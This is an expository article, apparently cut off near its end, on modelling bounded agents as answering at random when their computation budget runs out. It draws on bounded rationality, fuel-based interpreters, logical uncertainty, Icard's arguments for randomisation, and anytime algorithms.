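# Can bounded agents be modelled as giving random answers once their computation runs out?

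## An agent with a step budget and a fallback answer

A bounded agent is a person, program or organisation that has to decide with limited time, memory and information. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists model such agents in many ways. One of the simplest, the random-answer model, gives the agent a fixed number of computing steps, assumes that it reasons correctly while they last, and has it answer at random if they run out before it has finished. This model seems to have no founding paper, and its parts appear in several fields under different names. The alternatives are better known. In some, an agent that runs out of steps returns the best answer it has found so far, makes an informed guess or declines to answer. Other models have no cut-off and treat the agent's choices as noisy throughout.

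A simple program can find the last digit of the ten-thousandth prime number by testing 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on, counting primes until it reaches ten thousand. The ten-thousandth prime is 104,729, so the answer is 9. Since every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, there are only four possible answers. Now suppose the program has to stop after counting 6,000 primes. It has made no mistake, but it hasn't reached the answer. If it must output one anyway, that output has to come from something other than the computation, and the random-answer model uses a fair four-sided die.

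The economist Herbert Simon gave the study of choice under such limits its name and much of its programme. Standard theory described an "economic man" who knows his options and can compute which is best. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) proposed counting limits on computing capacity among the constraints on rational choice, just as an animal's top speed limits what it can choose to do. He introduced the term "bounded rationality" two years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) defines the term to cover limits of knowledge as well as of computation.

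Simon often used chess as an example. By his rough count, eight moves by each player in the middle game allow about 10^24 legal variations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 because he looked only for lines that lead to clearly won positions. His general rule, satisficing, has the agent examine options until one reaches a preset level of acceptability. The agent in the random-answer model instead stops when its steps run out, whether or not it has found an acceptable option.

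The random-answer model keeps only the computational half of Simon's idea. The agent in the prime example has all the information it needs, since the digit follows from the definition of a prime number, but it doesn't have time to derive the answer. This condition is usually called logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory cannot represent it, because the theory requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows from what it knows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the problem in the 1960s with a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

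### The definition

Let p be a program, let x be a question with k possible answers, exactly one of which is correct, and let the step budget B be a whole number. The agent runs p on x for at most B steps.

- If p halts within B steps, the agent outputs p(x).
- Otherwise the agent outputs the fallback.

Exhaustion means that the budget runs out before p halts. The random-answer model also assumes that p(x) is correct whenever p halts, and that the fallback is a random draw that does not depend on x. The agent can then err only by drawing a wrong answer after exhaustion.

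This definition lets the agent take up to B steps without penalty and no steps after that. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, distinguish two traditions in game theory. Models in the line of Rubinstein penalise an agent for computing, while models in the line of Neyman, like this definition, limit how much the agent can compute but do not penalise it. In one of their examples, though, a penalty acts as a hard deadline. An agent must say whether a number below 2^40 is prime. A correct answer is worth 10 units, but the agent loses 10 units if its program takes more than 2^20 steps, so a correct answer that comes late is worth nothing. They also let the agent be unsure whether its program will meet the deadline; it may, for instance, put the probability at two thirds.

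A fallback answer reduces how much an agent should be willing to pay for more steps. Suppose Savage's bettor can win $10 by naming the right digit of π. A blind guess among ten digits is worth $1 on average, so finishing the computation adds only $9. In general, with a prize V and k options, a completed computation is worth V(1 − 1/k) more than a guess, which is half the prize for a yes-or-no question.

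### Random, default and arbitrary fallbacks

A random fallback is drawn from a stated probability distribution, which is uniform over the k options unless otherwise specified. A default fallback is a single output fixed in advance, such as 7. An arbitrary fallback can be any output on any question, with no assumption about how it is chosen. The difference between "arbitrary" and "random" matters in a proof, even though the words are close to synonyms in everyday English, because a proof that allows arbitrary outputs can rely only on what holds in the worst case.

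A test of 100 four-option questions shows the difference. Suppose that the program finishes 60 of them within its budget.

With an arbitrary fallback, the agent gets at least 60 right, and no stronger guarantee is possible because the fallback may be wrong on all the other 40. With a uniform random fallback, the agent can expect 10 more correct answers, for a total of 70, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. It could still score exactly 60, but the probability of missing all 40 is 0.75^40, or about one in 100,000.

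The score of an agent with a default fallback depends on the answer key. If 7 is the correct answer to ten of the 40 unfinished questions, the agent scores exactly 70 every time it takes the test. If the examiner knows about the default and keeps 7 out of the key, the agent scores 60. A uniform draw protects against such an examiner because it picks the correct option with probability 1/4 whatever the key, provided the examiner sets the key before the draw and without knowing its result in advance.

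The distinction between a random and an arbitrary fallback also matters to anyone who has to act on the agent's output. Simon's paper sets out two classical rules of choice that fit the two cases. Under the max-min rule, one assumes that each option will have its worst possible outcome and picks the option where that outcome is best. Under the probabilistic rule, one picks the option with the highest expected value. For example, someone might have to choose between a sure payment of 0.2 and a ticket that pays 1 if the agent's answer to an unfinished question is correct. If the fallback is random, the ticket has an expected value of 0.25, so one picks it under the probabilistic rule. If the fallback is arbitrary, there is no probability from which to calculate an expected value, but the max-min rule still applies. The ticket's worst outcome is 0, so one takes the sure payment under that rule.

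Any guarantee that holds for an arbitrary fallback also holds for a random one, because an arbitrary fallback may be a random draw. The converse is false, so an author who writes that a bounded agent "does something arbitrary" when time runs out, and then uses the figure 1/k, is making an unstated assumption.

### Fuel

Programmers who verify software have a standard way to handle a computation that runs out of steps, and it doesn't involve guessing. They need one because several proof assistants, which are programs that check mathematical proofs, require every function to return a value on every input. Coq and HOL are two examples. *An Evaluation Function for Imp*, a chapter of the online Coq textbook Software Foundations, explains that if Coq accepted endless recursion, a function that only calls itself could pass for a proof of a false statement. But an interpreter for a programming language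 has to be able to run programs that loop forever, and a straightforward definition of one would loop too.

The remedy is to give the interpreter a counter. Kumar and Myreen (2018), in *Clocked Definitions in HOL*, describe it as a clock whose ticks act as fuel for the recursive calls. When the clock runs out, the interpreter returns a special value, "None", that stands for timeout. The interpreter therefore halts on every input, and it can still represent endless loops, because a program that never halts is one that times out for every initial setting of the clock. *A Comparison of Big-step Semantics Definition Styles* (2020) presents a typical definition in this style, in which the function first checks whether the clock has run out and returns the timeout value if it has.

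The textbook introduces this design after a flawed one. Its first interpreter with a counter returns an empty memory state when the counter runs out, which is a default fallback in the vocabulary above. The flaw, according to the chapter, is that one "can't tell, from its result" whether the program terminated normally or ran out of gas. The next version returns either "Some" followed by a state, or "None".

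A tick can be defined to measure different things. According to the same chapter, the counter should not be read as a number of evaluation steps. When two commands run in sequence, the interpreter passes the same counter value to both, so the counter limits how deeply the evaluation nests. A counter of 11 is therefore enough to run 1,024 assignments, if the programmer groups them in pairs, pairs of pairs, and so on. Kumar and Myreen distinguish such limits on depth from limits on length, where the second command receives only the ticks left over from the first. They also show that proofs become simpler when only the rounds of a loop use up a tick, since the rest of their small example language always terminates. The step budget B of the random-answer model is a limit on length, and every step counts towards it. Anyone who transfers a theorem from one setting to the other has to check which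 kind of counter it is about.

### Why a guess breaks monotonicity

If an interpreter reaches an answer with n units of fuel, it reaches the same answer with any larger amount, which makes fuel easy to reason about. Leroy (2010), in *Mechanized semantics*, states this for an interpreter that returns either a final state or the symbol ⊥, which means that the allowance was too small. He ranks ⊥ below every real result and states that if n ≤ m, the outcome with n is less than or equal to the outcome with m. More fuel can therefore turn ⊥ into a result but cannot change a result already reached.

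The interpreter returns a state for some budget n exactly when the program ends in that state, so if the program never ends, the interpreter returns ⊥ for every n. Software Foundations uses monotonicity to prove that a program cannot have two different results. If one run returns a state with i units of fuel and another does with j, raising both to i + j leaves their results unchanged and makes them the same run, so the results must agree. These facts let people speak of *the* result of a program without mentioning the budget.

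All of this depends on ⊥ being different from an answer. If the agent guesses a digit uniformly at random instead of returning ⊥, and the prime-counting program needs a million steps, the agent may output 3 with a budget of 500,000, 9 (the correct digit, by luck) with 600,000, and 1 with 700,000. With a million steps or more, it always outputs 9. The output at a small budget then has no fixed relation to the output at a larger one, and an observer who sees a 9 cannot infer that the program has halted. A program that never halts also yields an answer at every budget, so the test for endless loops no longer works.

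A weaker kind of monotonicity survives on average. The probability of a correct answer never falls as B grows, because a larger budget never reduces the share of questions that the program finishes, and a finished run is always correct while a guess may be wrong. The same is true of a default fallback when the question stands alone. The property can fail when the agent builds one answer out of several parts. Suppose an agent has to work out whether two bits are equal, both bits are 1, and the agent uses 0 for any bit it has not had time to compute. With no steps, it takes both to be 0 and correctly concludes that they are equal. With enough steps for one bit, it compares a 1 with a 0 and gets the question wrong. With enough for both, it is right again. More computation makes the agent worse in the middle case because it removes one of two errors that cancelled. If the agent instead flips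 a fair coin for each uncomputed bit, its accuracy is 1/2 in the first two cases and 1 in the third, so randomness restores the weaker property in this example. Randomness does not always restore it. Suppose the question is whether both bits are 1, and the first is 1 and the second is 0. Two coin flips lead to the correct "no" with probability 3/4, but once the agent has computed the first bit, the answer depends on a single flip and the probability drops to 1/2.

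Some theorems about fuel still hold when a guess replaces the timeout error. *Big-Stop Semantics* (2025) gives the usual fuel-based statement of type safety: with any amount of fuel, a well-typed expression evaluates either to a value of its own type or to a timeout error. A guess among the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9 is a value of the right type, so type safety would remain true, but it would not guarantee that the digit is correct.

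### The accuracy formula

Let H(B) be the share of questions that the program finishes within B steps, and A(B) the share that the agent answers correctly. The agent is correct on every finished question, and these contribute H(B). The remaining share, 1 − H(B), goes to the random fallback, which is correct once in k times. Adding the two gives

A(B) = H(B) + (1 − H(B)) / k.

With H = 0.6 and k = 4 the result is 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7, as in the test above. Without any steps the agent scores 1/k, the chance level, and if it finishes everything it scores 1. In between, each additional percentage point of finished questions raises accuracy by 1 − 1/k points: three quarters of a point with four options, half a point with two. If the agent in the primality example finishes in time with probability two thirds and otherwise flips a coin, it is right with probability 2/3 + 1/6, or five sixths. (Halpern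 and his colleagues give their agent the further option to pass, which the basic model leaves out.)

The formula holds even if the correct answers are unevenly spread over the options, because a uniform draw is equally likely to hit any of them. It does assume that the draw is independent of the question and that the program never halts with a wrong answer. If the program is correct on only a share q of the questions it finishes, the first term becomes qH(B), and accuracy may not approach 1 however large the budget. If q is below the chance level, accuracy can fall as the budget grows.

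Computer scientists use the same construction to turn Las Vegas algorithms into Monte Carlo algorithms. A Las Vegas algorithm makes random choices as it runs and is always correct when it stops, but its running time varies. Cutting it off at a fixed time, and outputting a random answer if it has not stopped, gives a Monte Carlo algorithm, which always finishes by the cutoff but may be wrong. The average running time alone is enough to bound the accuracy. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a running time exceeds five times its average is at most one fifth. A budget of five times the average therefore gives H of at least 0.8 and, with four options, an accuracy of at least 0.85.

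### What an average curve conceals

The agent's accuracy on a single question jumps from chance level to 100% once its budget reaches the number of steps the program needs. Average accuracy over many questions can instead rise gradually with the budget, as it would for ten four-option problems where the easiest needs one step, the next needs two, and so on up to ten.

| Step budget | Problems finished | Average accuracy on all ten | Accuracy on the problem that needs 7 steps |
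|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The average rises by 0.075 with every step, although the accuracy on any single problem does not rise this way. A second agent, whose accuracy on each of the ten problems started at 0.25 and rose by 0.075 per step, would produce exactly the same third column. Someone who saw only that column might therefore conclude that the first agent's answers also improve a little with each step.

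Solving the accuracy formula for H gives H = (kA − 1)/(k − 1). If an accuracy curve starts at or above chance level and never falls, this gives a share of finished problems that stays between 0 and 1 and never falls either. Some mix of easy and hard problems would therefore make the random-answer model fit any such curve, so a good fit is hardly evidence for the model. Only a curve that fell with a larger budget, or one that lay below 1/k, would by itself count against the model.

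Repeated runs on the same problem at the same budget do distinguish the two agents. With six steps, the random-answer agent is correct every time on six of the ten problems and a quarter of the time on the other four. The gradual improver is correct 70% of the time on every problem, so its chance of getting a given problem right in all ten of ten runs is less than 3%. A record of which answers came before the steps ran out and which came after would be better evidence, but outputs alone do not include it.

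### What the caller loses

Most interesting questions break down into smaller ones, with the answer to each step used in the next. For example, an agent might face a chain of five subproblems with two options each. It finishes each subproblem within its allotted steps with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and flips a coin if it does not finish.

Each link is correct with probability 0.9 + 0.1/2 = 0.95, so all five are correct with probability 0.95^5, or 77%. The agent solves all five with probability 0.9^5, or 59%. In the other 18 percentage points, the agent guesses at random on at least one link and every guess is correct. Nearly one in four of the runs that get everything right therefore includes a lucky guess. This proportion grows with the length of the chain. With twenty links, all are correct in 36% of runs, but the agent solves all of them in only 12%.

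In Leroy's definition of an interpreter with fuel, a timeout in one part makes the whole computation time out. The same chain would then return a correct answer in 59% of runs and time out in the other 41%. Silent guessing gets all five links right more often, in 77% of runs, but the other 23% contain errors and look no different from the successful runs.

A caller is whoever uses the output, whether a person or another part of the same program. If the agent reports a timeout, the caller can still flip a coin and obtain the 77%, whereas a caller who receives a silent guess cannot tell that the agent timed out. This is a good reason to report exhaustion even where the final decision will rest on a guess. In the four-option case with H = 0.6, the caller should give every silent answer a confidence of 0.7. With reports, the caller can place full confidence in 60% of the answers and 0.25 in the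 rest, and can direct further effort to the questions that need it.

The effect of further effort depends on where the 0.9 comes from. If the program makes random choices and a second attempt succeeds with the same probability, one retry per link raises the chance of solving all five from 59% to 95%. If the program is deterministic, 0.9 is the fraction of such subproblems it can solve within its budget. Running it again with the same budget ends in the same timeout, so the caller has to grant more steps. Unless the program reports its timeouts, the caller does not know which links to retry.

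The caller can recover some of the lost information by checking answers that are easy to verify, such as a proposed factor of a large number. Repeating the question can also expose a random fallback. With four options and a fresh draw each time, five exhausted runs have only a 1 in 256 chance of all giving the same answer, so disagreement soon reveals the guessing, though five runs take five times as many steps. Repetition doesn't expose a default fallback. An agent that always falls back on 7 gives the same answer every time, so it may look more trustworthy than one that guesses at random.

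### Describing, advising, simplifying

People use the random-answer model in three different ways, and a finding that rules it out for one use may not affect another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes theories that describe what agents do, theories that recommend what they should do, and the normative standard used to judge the result. In the random-answer model, the standard is the correct answer, however small the agent's budget. The encyclopedia gives the example of arithmetic, whose axioms are the same for children and adults, though nobody would teach both groups the same way.

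As a description, the model implies that an agent's answers after its computation runs out follow the stated distribution and do not depend on the question. One can test this by cutting short the deliberation of people or language models and looking at their answers. If the answers lean towards the correct option, or always towards the same wrong one, the uniform model is false as a description, even if it predicts average accuracy correctly.

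If the model is used as advice, the standard is different, and a random answer must be the best one available for the same number of steps. LessWrong's *Bounded Rationality* calls bounded rationality "a type of rationality, not a type of irrationality"; the aim is to show why some behaviour is the best that a limited agent can do. A random answer nearly meets this standard in the prime example, because an agent that has counted 6,000 primes has learned almost nothing about the last digit of the ten-thousandth. A chess player whose clock is running out can usually do better than a random move, because half an hour of analysis will have ruled out a number of moves.

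Advice also has to be something the agent can follow, which philosophers sum up as "ought implies can". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* opens with the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's example of a complete consistency check of only 140 independent beliefs, which involves about 1.4 × 10^42 cases and would take an ultra-fast supercomputer 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia calls these cases pairs of beliefs, but the number is 2^140, the number of ways to mark 140 statements true or false.) Telling a person to complete such a check is useless, but they could at least follow advice to stop after B steps and roll a die. Some philosophers, however, hold that a standard can bind an agent who is unable to meet it.

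The third use is as a simplifying assumption in proofs, with no claim about how real agents do or should behave. A theorist proving something about a bounded agent must specify what it outputs when its steps run out, and a uniform draw is easy to calculate with. Physicists leave friction out of a first model for similar reasons, and the economist Milton Friedman defended models in which people behave "as if" they were solving problems that they do not solve. It matters whether the theorem would still hold with a different fallback. It would if the proof uses only the fact that accuracy is at least H(B), but a proof that also relies on the additional (1 − H(B))/k applies only to agents that really do randomise, not to one that always outputs 7.

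## The case for random answers

Anyone who models a bounded agent has to decide how often it is right on questions it cannot finish. Accuracy above chance implies that the agent has some information about the answer, and getting that information takes computation. If the agent in the prime example named the correct last digit half the time after counting only 6,000 primes, it would need a second method for finding that digit, and the modeller would have to describe the method and count its steps. If the agent instead guesses uniformly at random, the modeller has no second method to account for.

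The model also has only one free parameter, the budget B, because the question fixes k and the program fixes how many steps each question takes. Anyone who knows the step counts can therefore test the model easily. Suppose an agent averages 55% on ten four-option problems, the first needing one step, the second two, and so on up to ten. Its budget must be four steps, so it should solve the first four problems every time and get each of the others right a quarter of the time.

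As the computation budget B grows, the agent's answers converge on those of an agent with unlimited computation, provided that the program halts on every question. If the program runs forever on a tenth of a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy levels off at 95%.

### A guarantee against the worst question

Suppose an adversary can ask any question and knows the program, the budget and the fallback probabilities, but not the result of the draw. The adversary will choose a question that the program cannot finish within the budget, so the agent's answer will come from the fallback. The fallback probabilities of the k options add up to 1, so the least likely option has a probability of at most 1/k. If the adversary picks a question whose correct answer is that option, the agent's chance of being right is at most 1/k. No fallback can therefore guarantee a higher chance than 1/k, and only the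 uniform fallback guarantees that much. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the guaranteed chance is 0.1, and with a default fallback, which always gives the same answer, it is 0.

Random guessing guarantees a smaller chance of being right as the number of options grows. The chance is one in four for the last digit of a large prime, which must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, and one in a million for an unknown six-digit code.

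A default can fail badly even without an adversary. Yudkowsky's *Worse Than Random* (2008) describes a program that tries to open a lock with 160,000 possible combinations by entering 0-0-0-0 repeatedly. Unless that is the combination, the lock never opens, whereas random entries would open it after 160,000 attempts on average. Yudkowsky concludes that adding randomness improves an algorithm only if some step was doing worse than random. Trying the combinations in order would take about 80,000 attempts on average, but the program would have to keep track of its place in the list.

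### The robot and the trillionth prime

*Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a robot that wins a cookie if it names the last digit of the trillionth prime within ten seconds. The robot cannot compute the digit in that time, so it can win only by guessing. The post's question is what reasoning would lead the robot, within the ten seconds, to be indifferent between 1, 3, 7 and 9.

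The proposed answer is to require the robot to be certain only of what it can deduce from its axioms before its time runs out, or within a million steps. It assigns probabilities to everything else by the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that contains the least information beyond what the robot has proved. In the simplest case, this makes all combinations of true and false statements that the robot has not ruled out equally likely.

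Before proving anything, the robot gives each statement a probability of 1/2, including "the last digit is 2". The ten statements about the last digit allow 1,024 combinations of true and false. A proof that at least one of them is true rules out one combination, leaving 1,023. The post works through a smaller case with three statements, A, B and C, of which exactly one is true. The robot starts with eight combinations and proves four theorems one at a time. The post gives only the probability of A until the last step, but the same rule gives the probabilities of B and C in the other two columns.

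| Latest theorem | Combinations left | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| At least one of the three is true | 7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 |
| A and B are not both true | 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| A and C are not both true | 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B and C are not both true | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If A is the true statement, the second and third theorems lower its probability from 4/7 to 1/4. More deduction can therefore make the robot less confident of the truth, even though every theorem is correct.

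The effect on the robot's choices is larger. The robot picks an option with the highest expected utility, which here means the most probable statement. If its time runs out after the second theorem, it picks C, and if it runs out after the third, it picks B or C. In both cases it cannot win if A is true. An agent that ignored its unfinished work and guessed uniformly among the three would have a one-in-three chance of winning at every stage, whichever statement was true. The robot also wins a third of the time on average over the three possibilities, so in this example using its partial results doesn't improve its average, and it is no longer guaranteed a one-in-three chance in every case.

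Partial results help more in other cases. A robot that has proved only that the last digit is odd and isn't 5 has raised its chance of a correct guess from 1/10 to 1/4. A modeller who sets k = 4 for the prime question in the random-answer model implicitly assumes that the agent has already made this deduction.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong post raised a problem with statements of the form "every number has property Q". The robot initially gives such a statement a probability of 1/2. The statement implies that 0 has the property, that 1 has it, and so on. The robot can usually prove these implications long before it can prove that any particular number has the property. After it has proved n implications and confirmed no cases, the probability is 1/(1 + 2^n), which is 1/3 after one implication and less than one in a thousand after ten. With more time, the robot can become almost sure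 that a true statement is false. The post's author agreed with the calculation but defended the result, arguing that such statements have many more ways to be false than to be true. Until the robot had a full proof, a coin flip would do better on every true statement of this kind and worse on every false one.

Another commenter thought that primes made the problem look too easy. Primes provably end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 equally often in the long run, so equal probabilities match the real frequencies. Other mathematical answers do not look like draws from a distribution. The commenter's example was the number of smooth structures (ways of doing calculus) on n-dimensional space, which is one for every n except 4, where there are uncountably many. The 1/k guarantee does not depend on real frequencies, because the randomness comes from the agent's own draw. But it does need a finite list of options,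 which the question about smooth structures does not provide.

### Equal beliefs and random answers

The robot's equal probabilities describe what it believes and don't require it to answer at random. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, makes the same distinction with the 10^100th digit of π. Most people would give each possible value a probability of about 1/10, although the digit is fixed. The last digit of the trillionth prime is also fixed, at 3. If a robot that gives 1, 3, 7 and 9 equal probability always picks the first option on its list, it will answer 1 and never win the cookie. If it rolls a fair four-sided die instead, it will win a quarter of the time.

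The same difference appears when the agent faces someone better informed. A commenter on *Approaching Logical Probability*, a later LessWrong post, pointed out that a person who knows the digits of π can take money from anyone who treats them as evenly distributed. If an agent charges ten cents, which seems fair, for a ticket that pays $1 when the buyer names a digit correctly, an informed buyer makes 90 cents on every ticket. An agent that names a digit at random itself is still right one time in ten. The 1/k guarantee applies to random answers and doesn't protect an agent that offers bets at its own probabilities.

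### The Bayesian argument against randomising

A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to whatever it is unsure of and picks the option with the highest expected utility. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, sets out why such an agent never needs to randomise. Let p(s) be the probability of state s, U(a, s) the utility of action a in that state, and δ(a) the probability that the agent takes action a. The expected utility of the random choice δ is

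V(δ) = Σ_a δ(a) · Σ_s p(s) U(a, s).

The inner sum is the expected utility of taking action a for certain. The value of a random choice is therefore a weighted average of the values of the fixed options, so it cannot exceed the value of the best one.

Suppose the robot gives the digit 3 a probability of 0.28 and the digits 1, 7 and 9 a probability of 0.24 each. It wins with probability 0.28 if it answers 3, but only 0.25 if it picks one of the four uniformly at random. If all four digits have a probability of exactly 1/4, picking at random does as well as any fixed answer. Icard makes the same point about rock-paper-scissors, where a player who thinks an opponent even slightly more likely to choose rock should play paper every time.

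This does not contradict the worst-case guarantee. p(s) is fixed in the formula, but an adversary who knows the fallback probabilities picks the question in response to them, so p(s) changes with δ. Icard sets such cases aside because randomising is then trivially useful. He asks whether an agent has reason to randomise when its choice does not affect the state.

Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, shows how limits on computation could defeat the argument. If the value of a program is its expected utility minus a penalty for the computation it uses, a randomising program can be the best one if it uses less computation than the deterministic programs whose behaviour it mixes. The penalty can also explain why an agent stops before it has found the best answer. But returning a default such as 7 then takes no more computation than a random draw, so the penalty gives little support to a random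 fallback.

### When there is no time left to think

Icard argues that there are two good reasons to randomise. The first is that an agent that cannot think any further should take whichever option looks best at that moment, which may be to choose at random. His example is a penalty kick in football. The kicker wants to send the ball to the side that the goalkeeper does not choose, and each tries to anticipate the other. With a fraction of a second left, the kicker cannot work out how likely the goalkeeper is to go left. But if he picks a side at random, he has at least an even chance of avoiding the goalkeeper, however clever the goalkeeper is. More thought might have led to a better fixed choice, but the kicker had no time for it, so this is no objection to his decision.

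The Bayesian argument does not refute this reason, because it starts from a set of probabilities, and working out sensible probabilities also takes time. This reason is the closest Icard's paper comes to justifying random answers when computation runs out. But it applies only when a random option looks best, which is not always the case.

An agent that has used up its computation cannot compare fallbacks, so it must have chosen one earlier, or a designer must have chosen one for it. A designer with time to think can estimate how often each answer is correct, and the Bayesian argument then applies to the design. If 7 is the most common correct answer to the questions the agent will fail to finish, a default of 7 scores higher on average than a uniform draw. The case for a uniform draw is stronger when the designer knows nothing about the questions, or when someone else will choose them after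 seeing the design.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes regarded randomness as a substitute for thought. In the version of his principle that Icard quotes, every randomised method has a non-randomised rival that gets better results from the same data "but requires more thinking". *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, another LessWrong post, words the principle differently but keeps this proviso. The principle has force against designers who randomise, because they can often do the extra thinking. It does not count against random answers from an agent that has run out of computation, because that agent cannot think any further.

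Research on computational complexity gives Jaynes partial support. According to Icard, the standard definition of feasible randomised computation covers yes-or-no questions. The program must answer each one correctly with probability at least 0.99, and its running time may grow no faster than a polynomial in the length of the question. Most researchers now believe that a deterministic program can also solve any such problem in polynomial time. The deterministic program could still be much slower, though, so an agent with a fixed step budget might not be able to finish running it. The definition also allows any threshold above one half in place of 0.99, but not one half itself, so a program that only flipped a coin would not count as solving anything.

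### Randomness and limited memory

Icard's second reason to randomise is limited memory. Random changes to what a memory-limited agent remembers can improve its performance, even if it can think for as long as it likes. His main example builds on work from 1970 and 1971 by the information theorists Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover.

An agent watches repeated flips of one of two coins and must guess which one it is. Coin 1 lands heads 99% of the time and coin 2 lands heads 90% of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. With unlimited memory, the agent could count the tails and would soon be almost certain. But this agent has only two memory states, guessing coin 1 in state 1 and coin 2 in state 2.

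The best deterministic rule is to start in state 1, move to state 2 at the first tails and stay there. After 100 flips, the probability that coin 1 has produced no tails is 0.99^100, or about 37%, while coin 2 has almost certainly produced at least one. The agent is right about 37% of the time if the coin is coin 1 and nearly always if it is coin 2, for an average of 68%. Its accuracy falls to 57% after 200 flips and is barely better than chance after 500, because both coins will almost certainly have landed tails at least once by then.

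The randomised rule is the same except that, in state 2, each heads sends the agent back to state 1 with a probability of about 0.03. A long run of heads, which is much more common with coin 1, will probably undo an earlier move to state 2. After the first few dozen flips, this agent stays right about 77% of the time. The deterministic agent is right more often until about the sixtieth flip, because an early tails is good evidence for coin 2, but it cannot correct a mistake.

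| Flips observed | Deterministic rule | Randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68% | 77% |
| 200 | 57% | 77% |
| 500 | 50% | 77% |

The Bayesian argument fails here because it compares a random choice with the fixed options it mixes. After 500 flips, every deterministic agent with two memory states performs at chance level, so a random choice among them does too. No such mixture can reproduce the randomised agent's behaviour.

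None of this supports answering at random once computation runs out. In both machines, each memory state has one fixed guess, and only the moves between states are random. If the randomised agent flipped a coin for its answer instead of giving its current state's guess, its accuracy would fall from 77% to 50%. Randomising the deterministic agent's answer after it has watched 500 flips would not help either. By then it is almost certainly in state 2 whichever coin it has been watching, so its memory holds almost no information about which coin it is.

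Another of Icard's examples does involve a random action. A driver will pass 35 stop signs at empty intersections. A patrol officer is watching each one with probability 0.1, and a ticket costs 20 units. Stopping K times costs 1.1^K units in total, so each stop costs more than the one before. The best plan is to stop 32 times and skip three, at an expected cost of 27.1 units, but a driver with no memory of earlier signs cannot carry it out. For that driver, always stopping costs 28.1 units and always skipping costs about 70, but skipping each sign with probability 0.1 costs only 27.4 on average. The right probability depends on the costs, and the driver or a designer has to work it out in advance. Flipping a fair coin at each sign, which is the random-answer model's uniform draw, would cost 40.5 units on average, much more than always stopping.

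Pigeons also seem to use randomness in place of memory. In a 1993 experiment by Machado, which Icard describes, pigeons pecked a left or a right key and received more food the more evenly their pecks covered all possible sequences of a given length. For length one, the best fixed pattern is to alternate left and right, which the pigeons routinely learned. For length two, it is to peck left twice and then right twice, which they learned with a little more difficulty. For length three, the shortest perfect pattern has eight pecks (LLLRLRRR), and no pigeon learned it. Instead, almost all of them came to peck in a way that was statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. This resembles a random fallback for an agent that has run out of memory rather than steps. However, random pecking was nearly the best response because the experiment rewarded varied behaviour, which a question with a single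 correct answer does not.

### Has anyone proposed the model?

Nobody seems to have explicitly proposed the random-answer model as a general account of bounded agents. Converting a Las Vegas algorithm into a Monte Carlo algorithm has the same structure, but it is a technique for writing programs with a fixed running time.

The most similar idea may be what Icard calls "randomness as default". On this view, the agent starts undecided, with some probability of taking each action, and deliberation gradually shifts those probabilities towards the best one. Larger shifts take more resources, so an agent with few resources stays close to its starting probabilities. If those are equal, it behaves like the random-answer agent at both extremes, guessing uniformly with no resources and choosing the best option with unlimited ones. With limited resources, Icard's agent is more likely to choose better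 options on every question, whereas the random-answer agent is certain of the answer to some questions and guesses uniformly on the rest.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of posts on LessWrong, also comes close to modelling random answers, with an algorithm that predicts the bits of a sequence that takes a long time to compute. The algorithm samples programs at random until it finds one that reproduces the bits known so far, then runs that program for a limited number of steps. It predicts 1 if the program outputs 1 in time, and 0 otherwise. The choice of program is therefore random, but the prediction when the steps run out is always 0. If the true bit is 1, that prediction is wrong, whereas a coin flip would be right half the time.

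## The case for returning the best answer so far

The random-answer model discards everything an agent has worked out before its steps run out. This loses almost nothing in the prime example, but in other tasks an agent that stops halfway often has something usable, such as a complete route that is longer than necessary or an estimate with a wide margin of error. The agent can then return its best result so far.

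Computer scientists began to design such agents in the late 1980s. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, describe a robot that has to classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. A partition hides part of the belt, and someone behind it puts objects on at irregular intervals, so the robot sometimes has plenty of time for an object and sometimes very little. Dean and Boddy wanted programs that could cope with both situations, and named them anytime algorithms. They list three properties:

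- The robot can suspend the program and resume it later at negligible cost.
- The robot can stop the program at any moment and will get some answer.
- The answers improve with time in a well-behaved way.

An agent that guesses when it is stopped also gives some answer at any moment, but it doesn't improve steadily, since its chance of being right on a single problem stays at 1/k until the program finishes. An algorithm's performance profile is the function that maps each amount of computation to the expected quality of the answer.

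### A courier that improves its route

Boddy and Dean (1989), in *Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems*, consider a robot courier whose task is to deliver parcels in Manhattan and finish as early as possible. The courier starts with any complete tour of its stops, chosen at random if necessary. It then looks for pairs of legs to swap for two others that would shorten the tour.

For example, suppose six stops are arranged in two rows of three, one block apart. A, B and C form the bottom row from left to right, and D, E and F form the top row from right to left, so D is above C and F is above A. The courier can travel in straight lines and must return to the starting point.

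| Exchanges made | Tour | Length in blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A D B E C F | 9.30 |
| 1 | A C E B D F | 8.83 |
| 2 | A B E C D F | 7.41 |
| 3 | A B D C E F | 6.83 |
| 4 | A B C D E F | 6.00 |

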